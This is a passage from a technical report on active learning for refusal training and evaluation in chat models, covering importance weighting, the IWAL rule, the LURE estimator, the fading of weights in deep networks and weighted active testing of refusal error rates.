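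Finding a cluster of confident errors doesn't guarantee that training will correct it. A handful of random examples among thousands of borderline ones may barely change the model. It makes more sense to search the pool for prompts similar to those examples and label enough of them to move the boundary. Velipasaoglu and colleagues' search for unusual terms and the graph search at Google both work this way.

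## Whether importance weighting corrects the boundary

Importance weighting keeps the prompts that the loop selected but changes how much each one counts in training, whereas random sampling and clustering change which prompts get labels. Each selected prompt's loss gets a weight of 1/p, where p is the probability that the prompt would be selected. A prompt with a 1-in-20 chance of selection therefore counts 20 times, to represent similar prompts that the loop did not select.

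In the earlier pool, 90% of prompts are easy (average loss 0.1) and 10% are borderline (average loss 0.7), but the selected training set is 20% easy and 80% borderline. Dividing each group's share of the pool by its share of the training set gives a weight of 4.5 for easy prompts and 0.125 for borderline ones. The weighted average loss is

0.2 × 4.5 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.125 × 0.7 = 0.16

This matches the average over the pool, while the unweighted average is 0.58.

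*Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) gives the general form. Let Pᵢ be the probability of labelling prompt i, and let Qᵢ be 1 if the developer labels it and 0 otherwise. The weighted estimate over n prompts is

(1/n) Σᵢ (Qᵢ / Pᵢ) L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

Qᵢ/Pᵢ equals 1 on average, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions of the selection. This requires only that every Pᵢ is above zero, because weighting cannot correct for a prompt that has no chance of being selected.

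Shimodaira and Bach showed that, with plentiful data, such weights lead a misspecified model to the parameters that best fit the pool. In refusal training, labels are scarce and each round of selection depends on the previous ones, so this result is harder to achieve.

### A selection rule with a guarantee

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, designed the selection rule and the weights together. Prompts arrive one at a time, and the learner handles each as follows:

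1. Compute a probability pₜ from the prompt and all the labels collected so far.
2. Request a label with probability pₜ, and otherwise skip the prompt.
3. Give a labelled prompt the weight 1/pₜ.
4. Choose the model with the lowest weighted loss.

To set pₜ, the learner keeps a set Hₜ of candidate models whose weighted loss is within a margin Δₜ of the best. With losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the probability is

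pₜ = the largest value of L(y, f(xₜ)) − L(y, g(xₜ)), over all f and g in Hₜ and both labels y

The learner always requests a label for a prompt when two surviving candidates disagree completely about it, and never requests one when they all make the same prediction.

Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the best model in the class always remains a candidate, and the chosen model's population loss exceeds that of the best by at most 2Δ, where Δ shrinks roughly as 1/√t. Very large weights do not invalidate this result, because a prompt gets a small pₜ only when the candidates' losses on it are nearly equal. The weighted difference between two candidates' losses on one prompt therefore never exceeds 1.

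The rule would find the mistake in Dasgupta and Hsu's four-group example because the candidates disagree about the overlooked group, so pₜ is 1 for every point in it.

The theorem allows a misspecified model and selection that depends on earlier labels, but it assumes that all examples come from one fixed distribution and that the learner searches a finite list of candidate models. The bound is also loose. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 prompts and a 5% chance of failure, it guarantees only that the chosen model's loss is within 0.34 of the best, on a scale from 0 to 1.

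Nobody can search every plausible setting of a language model's parameters, but Beygelzimer and colleagues also tested a version that needs less computation. It trains ten decision trees on the first tenth of the data and measures how much they disagree. It never lets pₜ fall below 0.1, which protects against a mistake that all ten trees share. With this minimum, however, the developer must label at least a tenth of the prompts, or 100,000 from a pool of a million. Labeling only 1,000 of them would require a minimum below 0.001 and allow weights above 1,000.

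On five benchmark datasets, the version that needs less computation requested 40–82% of the labels. On four of them, its error rate was within 0.8 percentage points of the rate from training on every label. On the fifth, which had only 230 test examples, its error rate was 3.1 points lower. The original rule, applied to handwritten 3s and 5s, matched full labelling with less than a third of the labels. These savings are moderate, and they were measured against full labelling rather than against the same number of random labels.

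Disagreement among annotators further limits how many labels active learning can save. The bound on the number of labels includes a term proportional to L\*T, where L\* is the loss of the best available model and T is the number of prompts seen. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that no active learner can avoid a term of this kind. If annotators disagree so often that even the best refusal model has a substantial loss, the learner has to keep requesting labels at a steady rate.

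### Weights for a fixed pool

Safety teams usually select from a fixed pool and label each prompt at most once. Farquhar and colleagues show that ordinary inverse-probability weights are wrong in this setting. Let N be the size of the pool, M the number of labels, and qₘ the probability with which the loop picked its mth prompt from those still unlabelled. The obvious weight is wₘ = 1/(N qₘ). Averaging over the prompts the loop could have picked at that step gives

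E[wₘLₘ] = (1/N) × (total loss of the prompts still unlabelled)

The estimate is too low because the total leaves out the prompts labelled in earlier steps. If a developer picked prompts uniformly until the whole pool had labels, the weights would fall from 1 for the first prompt to 1/N for the last. Their average would be about one half, so the estimated loss would be about half the true loss. The error is tiny when the developer labels only a small part of the pool.

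The missing losses are known, because people have already labelled those prompts. Farquhar and colleagues add them back:

aₘ = wₘLₘ + (1/N)(L₁ + … + Lₘ₋₁)

Each aₘ is now an unbiased estimate of the average loss. A plain average of these terms counts early labels too heavily, because the first loss appears in every later term. Farquhar and colleagues therefore multiply each aₘ by

cₘ = N(N − M) / [(N − m)(N − m + 1)]

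before averaging. These constants add up to M, so the result remains unbiased.

To find the final weight on one loss Lₘ, collect every term that contains it. Its own term contributes (N − M) / [(N − m)(N − m + 1)qₘ]. The later terms contribute (1/N)(cₘ₊₁ + … + c_M), which simplifies to 1 − (N − M)/(N − m). Adding the two gives the levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE:

R_LURE = (1/M) Σₘ vₘLₘ, with vₘ = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1]

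A uniform choice at step m would pick each remaining prompt with probability 1/(N − m + 1). A prompt picked with that probability gets a weight of 1, and the weight falls as the probability rises. The average weight is 1 at every step, and if the developer labels the whole pool, all weights equal 1.

LURE is unbiased for any fixed model, provided that every unlabelled prompt has some chance of being picked next. If the loop gives a set of prompts no chance, the estimate falls short by their total loss divided by N. Suppose 0.5% of a pool is harmful requests that the model confidently answers, each with a loss of 4. Excluding them makes the estimated average loss 0.02 too low, which is an eighth of the 0.16 average in the pool above. A loop that always takes the most uncertain prompts gives nearly all prompts no chance of being picked.

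### Giving every prompt a chance

One remedy is to turn uncertainty scores into probabilities with a softmax, which makes the chance of picking a prompt with score s proportional to exp(Ts). *Depth Uncertainty Networks for Active Learning* (Murray, Allingham and colleagues, 2021) applies this to BALD scores with T = 10. A prompt with a score of 0.49 is then about 134 times as likely to be picked as one with a score of 0. Raising T to 100 would increase that ratio to more than 10²¹, so the prompt with a score of 0 would practically never be picked.

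Farquhar and colleagues also suggest picking a prompt uniformly at random with a small probability ε and using the ordinary selection rule otherwise. This satisfies the theorem, but it works badly if the ordinary rule always takes the single most uncertain prompt. With ε = 0.1, a pool of 100,000 and 100 labels, about ten random prompts would get weights near 10, and the other 90 would get weights of 0.001 or less. The prompts selected for uncertainty would then have almost no effect on weighted training. Softmax avoids this by spreading its choices over many uncertain prompts.

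A less extreme example shows what weighting costs. Suppose that the loop draws uncertain prompts from the same pool at five times the uniform rate and confident ones at a tenth of it. For the probabilities to add up to 1, about 18% of the pool must be uncertain. With 100 labels, the result is:

| | Share of the pool | Labels | LURE weight | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain prompts | 18% | 92 | about 0.20 | 19% |
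| Confident prompts | 82% | 8 | about 9.99 | 81% |

The weights restore the two groups to nearly their shares of the pool, but eight prompts now determine most of the training loss. The effective sample size measures this loss of information:

(Σ v)² / Σ v² = (92 × 0.20 + 8 × 9.99)² / (92 × 0.20² + 8 × 9.99²) ≈ 12

For a quantity that varies equally among the eight confident prompts and the other 92, the 100 weighted labels are about as informative as labels from 12 randomly selected prompts. An annotation error on a confident prompt also has 50 times the influence of an error on one of the others.

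Suppose that 500 of the confident prompts form a cluster of harmful requests that the model answers. The loop has only about a 5% chance of selecting at least one of them, compared with 39% for 100 random labels. If it selects none, weighting cannot correct the boundary there. If it selects one, that prompt carries about 10% of the training weight, although the cluster is 0.5% of the pool. The estimate is right on average over many runs, but it can be far off in the single run a developer has.

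Effective sample size can understate the precision of a weighted estimate because it ignores the losses. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the chance of picking each prompt is proportional to its loss, the weighted estimate equals the pool's average exactly, for any number of labels. High-loss prompts then have small weights, so the product of weight and loss stays steady. The losses are unknown before labelling, but uncertainty is a reasonable guide to them for borderline prompts. For confident mistakes it is misleading, because the loss is high but the chance of being picked is low.

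### Training with the weights

Farquhar and colleagues tested the weights in two very different models. One was linear regression on curved data, where no straight line fits. Unweighted training put too much emphasis on the unusual points the loop had picked. Training with LURE weights produced almost the same line as training on labels for the whole pool, and it lowered the loss on new data even with few labels.

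They also trained a Bayesian convolutional network with about 80,000 parameters on images of handwritten digits. (A Bayesian network represents many plausible settings of its weights, which makes BALD practical.) LURE removed the bias from estimates of the network's loss, and those estimates varied no more than the unweighted ones. But training with LURE slightly worsened the network's loss on new images and reduced its accuracy a little more. The results were similar or neutral with images of clothing, with balanced classes and with another approximation to Bayesian inference.

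Their explanation is that two biases partly cancel. Selecting difficult examples makes the training loss too high, while overfitting makes it too low. For example, if a network's true loss is 0.30, overfitting might lower the loss on its training examples by 0.10 and selecting difficult ones might raise it by 0.08. The unweighted training loss would then be 0.28, close to the true loss. Weighting would correct only for the selection, leaving a training loss of 0.20. On this account, selecting difficult examples accidentally acts as regularisation, meaning that it discourages the model from fitting its training data too closely.

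The measurements fit this explanation. In linear regression, overfitting bias was small compared with sampling bias, so removing sampling bias helped. For the digits, the two biases were about the same size and had opposite signs. For clothing, overfitting bias was much larger, so correcting sampling bias could make only a little difference.

Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, looked for a neural network that would benefit from training with LURE. They tried depth uncertainty networks, which average the predictions of their shallower and deeper parts. These networks give more weight to the shallow, simpler parts when data are scarce, so they should overfit less. On nine regression datasets, with 40 repetitions each, LURE again removed the bias from loss estimates, and the networks overfitted less than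 the standard alternative, Monte Carlo dropout. But training with LURE barely changed the networks' loss on new data.

Murray and colleagues take this as evidence against cancellation. They argue that overfitting bias, which comes from the training set, is not comparable with sampling bias, and that overfitting is part of the model's variance. Variance adds to the error whatever the sign of the bias, so overfitting cannot cancel sampling bias. In their view, weights reduce bias but increase variance, and the two effects offset each other. A linear model needs little data to fit, so it gains from the lower bias without much extra variance.

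Their experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because the paper contradicts itself about which bias was larger. Its introduction says that sampling bias was larger in depth uncertainty networks, in which case Farquhar and colleagues would predict an improvement. A later passage says that overfitting bias was larger for the datasets shown, which would fit the lack of improvement. The variance explanation is more convincing on general grounds, since an effective sample size of 12 out of 100 is a large and predictable loss. Under either explanation, weighting should help little when a flexible model is trained on few labels.

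Weighting also removes any advantage that selection had. In Mussmann and Liang's simulation with four clusters, uncertainty selection could end up better or worse than random selection. Weighted training minimises the same loss as training on randomly selected data, so with enough labels and a chance of selecting every point, it should reach the same boundary, without the better or worse results that uncertainty selection can produce.

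### Why weights fade in deep networks

A weight changes the boundary only if the model has to trade some examples off against others. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested networks that could classify their whole training set correctly. They trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after 1,000 epochs the networks labeled about the same share of images as dogs for most of the weights tested. Networks trained with different class weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting parameters.

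The theory is simplest for a linear classifier with perfectly separable classes. As training continues, the model's scores keep growing because more confident correct predictions always lower the cross-entropy loss. The loss on a correctly classified example with score z is roughly e⁻ᶻ, so the examples nearest the boundary soon account for almost all of the remaining loss. The boundary approaches the maximum-margin boundary, which has the widest gap between the classes.

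The boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes depends on where the examples are, not on how often each one appears. Giving an example a weight of 10 is the same as including ten copies of it, which doesn't move that boundary. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account that also covers deep networks.

Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the effect of importance weights. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Reversing 5% of the labels also failed to restore it, since the network could still fit every label. Removing examples of one class did change the final predictions. This suggests that the choice of prompts in a refusal dataset may matter more than their weights. However, these experiments gave every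 example in a class the same weight, whereas selection weights vary between prompts within a class.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, traced the fading to the shape of the loss. With cross-entropy, giving a correctly classified example a weight of 10 has the same effect as lowering its score by ln 10, or about 2.3. That change is large when typical scores are near 5 but negligible when they are near 500. Wang and colleagues replaced the loss's exponential tail with a polynomial one, such as 1/z, where z is the score. An example with weight w then has a loss of w/z, whose slope has size w/z², so a weight of 10 balances a score about 3.2 times as large, however large the scores become. They proved that with this kind of loss, the final linear boundary depends on the weights.

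They tested this loss on images of cats and dogs with a 10-to-1 imbalance, and on photographs of faces in which the smallest of four groups had 33 training examples. When networks were trained until they fitted every example, those trained with this loss were up to 9% more accurate on the test set than those trained with weighted cross-entropy. Their theory also implies that the usual weights can be too small. In one setting with an imbalance of τ to 1, the error fell when the rare class had a weight near τ³ instead of τ.

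Wang and colleagues show that importance weights can work in large networks. They corrected shifts between known classes and groups in images, using a loss that developers do not normally use for language models. Weighted training with ordinary cross-entropy also improved when they stopped it before the networks fitted every example, which is much closer to how developers fine-tune chat models.

### Short and low-rank fine-tuning

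In their language-model experiment, Byrd and Lipton trained BERT to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning. Developers usually fine-tuned BERT for three or four epochs, but with the more extreme weights its predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle. A run of the usual length would have ended while the weights still had a strong effect.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain the early effect with a small model. They took four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 training examples each and two with ten. Without re-weighting, a network separated the two common classes by step 40, separated the common classes from the rare ones by step 150, and began to tell the rare classes apart only around step 183. With re-weighting, it learned all these distinctions by about step 70. In their theory, the time needed to learn a distinction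 is inversely proportional to its strength in the data. Re-weighting makes the strengths equal, which changes when the model learns each distinction but not what it has learned by the end of training.

Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains small matrices added to its layers. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) describes a typical short run on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, with rank-16 matrices, one epoch and batches of 16. At that rank, LoRA trains about 42 million parameters, far more than the number of labels in most refusal datasets. The model is therefore not comparable to a linear regression with fewer parameters than labels, even though the added matrices are low-rank.

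If a developer trained a LoRA model to its optimum, the importance weights might stop mattering. *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) proves that, in a simplified classification problem with suitable regularisation, part of the best adapter is exactly the maximum-margin solution for the fine-tuning data. A single epoch is unlikely to reach that optimum. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) summarises results by Xu and colleagues showing that, after a limited number of steps, the weights can still affect how well a model generalises.

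Short fine-tuning is therefore probably a case where weights move the boundary but a flexible model barely needs them. Covariate shift alone does not bias such a model's predictions on labeled prompts, and the weights add variance. In the example with 100 labels, a batch of 16 might contain one confident prompt with a weight of 10 and 15 uncertain ones with weights of 0.2. The confident prompt would supply 77% of the batch's total weight. If it were an ordinary request that the model already answers well, the model would learn almost nothing from that step.

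Weighting is more likely to correct the boundary when only a small part of a model is trainable. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies loss weights for retraining only a network's last layer, when that layer has too few parameters to fit every example. It also cites a finding that weights affect larger models less than smaller ones. A guard model made by training one new layer on a frozen network would be closer to linear regression than a fully fine-tuned chat model is.

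Developers can also make the weights less extreme. Zhao and Thrampoulidis use the square root of the usual class weight, which earlier experiments had found robust. In the example, this would give uncertain prompts a weight of 0.45 and confident ones 3.16. The effective sample size would rise from 12 to 45, but confident prompts would carry only 38% of the total weight, less than half their share of the pool. Shimodaira's warning that the theoretically correct weight may not be best with limited data applies here.

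Recent work on language models mostly uses weights for a different purpose. *DataFlex* (2026) reviews methods for large-scale training, including one that emphasises hard samples and another that gives larger weights to examples with higher losses. On a training set full of borderline prompts, such weights would probably increase the imbalance that LURE removes. None of these papers trains a chat model on actively selected refusals with and without selection weights, so the case against weighting in that setting is inferred from other models.

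Even a perfect correction would restore only the distribution of the pool. If a developer built the pool from a collection of harmful prompts and a set of ordinary instructions, the weights would reproduce that mixture, even if users send a different one. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect LURE to help less when the training data do not represent the test data.

### Estimating refusal errors

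Weighting works better for evaluation than for training because the model is fixed and the test prompts were not used to train it. No overfitting bias offsets the correction, and LURE's guarantee applies directly. Leaving out the weights can make the result badly wrong.

Suppose that a refusal model is wrong about 30% of the uncertain prompts in the pool of 100,000 and 1% of the confident ones. Its overall error rate is 6.3%. A test that draws uncertain prompts at five times the uniform rate and confident ones at a tenth of it would find errors on about 28% of the selected prompts. LURE corrects this on average, but the precision of the result depends on the selection rates:

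| Rate for uncertain prompts, relative to uniform | Rate for confident prompts | Standard error with 100 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.4 percentage points |
| 3 | 0.55 | 1.7 percentage points |
| 5 | 0.1 | 3.0 percentage points |

With the moderate rates in the middle row, 100 labels give about as much precision as 200 random ones. Strongly preferring uncertain prompts, as in the last row, does worse than random selection because a single error among the few confident prompts selected has a weight of 10.

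Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, applied LURE to language models that classify text. They used a second model, called a surrogate, to predict the correct label for every unlabelled test example. Instead of training the surrogate, they put a few randomly chosen labelled examples in its prompt. Their method then picked each test example with probability proportional to the loss the tested model would have if the surrogate's prediction were correct.

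They compared this with random testing on four datasets, for two sizes of Llama 2 with and without examples in the prompt. With budgets of up to 400 labels, it reduced the squared error of the loss estimate by a median of 32%, so random testing would need roughly 47% more labels to match it. The dataset closest to a refusal task consisted of sentences from a white supremacist forum, 11% of which were labelled as hate speech. A 7-billion-parameter surrogate worked well for testing a model ten times its size.

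A surrogate can also select some of the tested model's confident mistakes for labeling, which the tested model's own uncertainty cannot do. Suppose that a chat model has a 2% chance of refusing a harmful request, and that a surrogate gives "refuse" a 90% chance of being right. The selection score, −0.9 ln 0.02 − 0.1 ln 0.98, is about 3.5. A prompt for which both probabilities are 50% scores 0.69, so the test is five times as likely to pick the confident mistake. If the surrogate also gives "refuse" only a 2% chance, the mistake's score falls to 0.1. The test can still pick it, but is a seventh as likely to do so as to pick the 50% prompt.

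This is a good reason to take the surrogate from a different model family. Berrada and colleagues found that Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, was particularly efficient for testing Llama on difficult exam questions, and they attribute this to the diversity between the families. They also found that selection worked using only the surrogate's entropy, without running the tested model on the whole pool. For refusals, this method would save computation but lose much of the benefit just described. A surrogate that is 90% sure has an entropy of 0.33, so the confident mistake would again rank below a borderline prompt.

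The method failed in one case, which used a 70-billion-parameter surrogate to test a model of the same size on film reviews. The failure was caused by wrong labels. The tested model had a very high loss on 45 examples, 75% of which were mislabeled, and the selection rule picked these annotation errors because they looked like model errors. Removing the high-loss examples from the pool solved the problem. Refusal tests need a different remedy because their high-loss prompts also include the real failures. Several annotators could check each of these prompts instead.

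A chat model's over-refusal rate is a fraction of harmless prompts rather than of all prompts. A developer can calculate it by using LURE to estimate the share of the pool that is both harmless and refused, then the share that is harmless, and dividing the first by the second. Dividing introduces some bias, which becomes small as the number of labels grows. The same method gives the harmful compliance rate when applied to harmful prompts, but it requires many more labels because those prompts are rare.

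Weighted testing also does not replace a random sample for ruling out confident errors. If a 3,000-prompt test sampled prompts the model is confident about at a tenth of the uniform rate, it would include about 245 of them instead of 2,450. If the model made no errors on those 245, its error rate on confident prompts could still be as high as 1.2%, compared with 0.12% if it made none on 2,450.

A developer normally runs such a test once, and so has to judge its precision from a single set of labels. Berrada and colleagues estimate the error by repeatedly resampling the weighted losses (the bootstrap). Their nominal 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time overall, and about 94% of the time in most settings with at least 100 labels. But resampling cannot reveal a cluster that the test missed, because it draws only on prompts that people have already labelled.

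Berrada and colleagues tested classification rather than refusals. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) continues research on the method, drawing on a survey-sampling rule that allocates labels to each group of examples in proportion to the group's size times the spread of its outcomes. For refusals, this would favour groups in which a model makes many errors, while still giving labels to the large groups in which it makes few.
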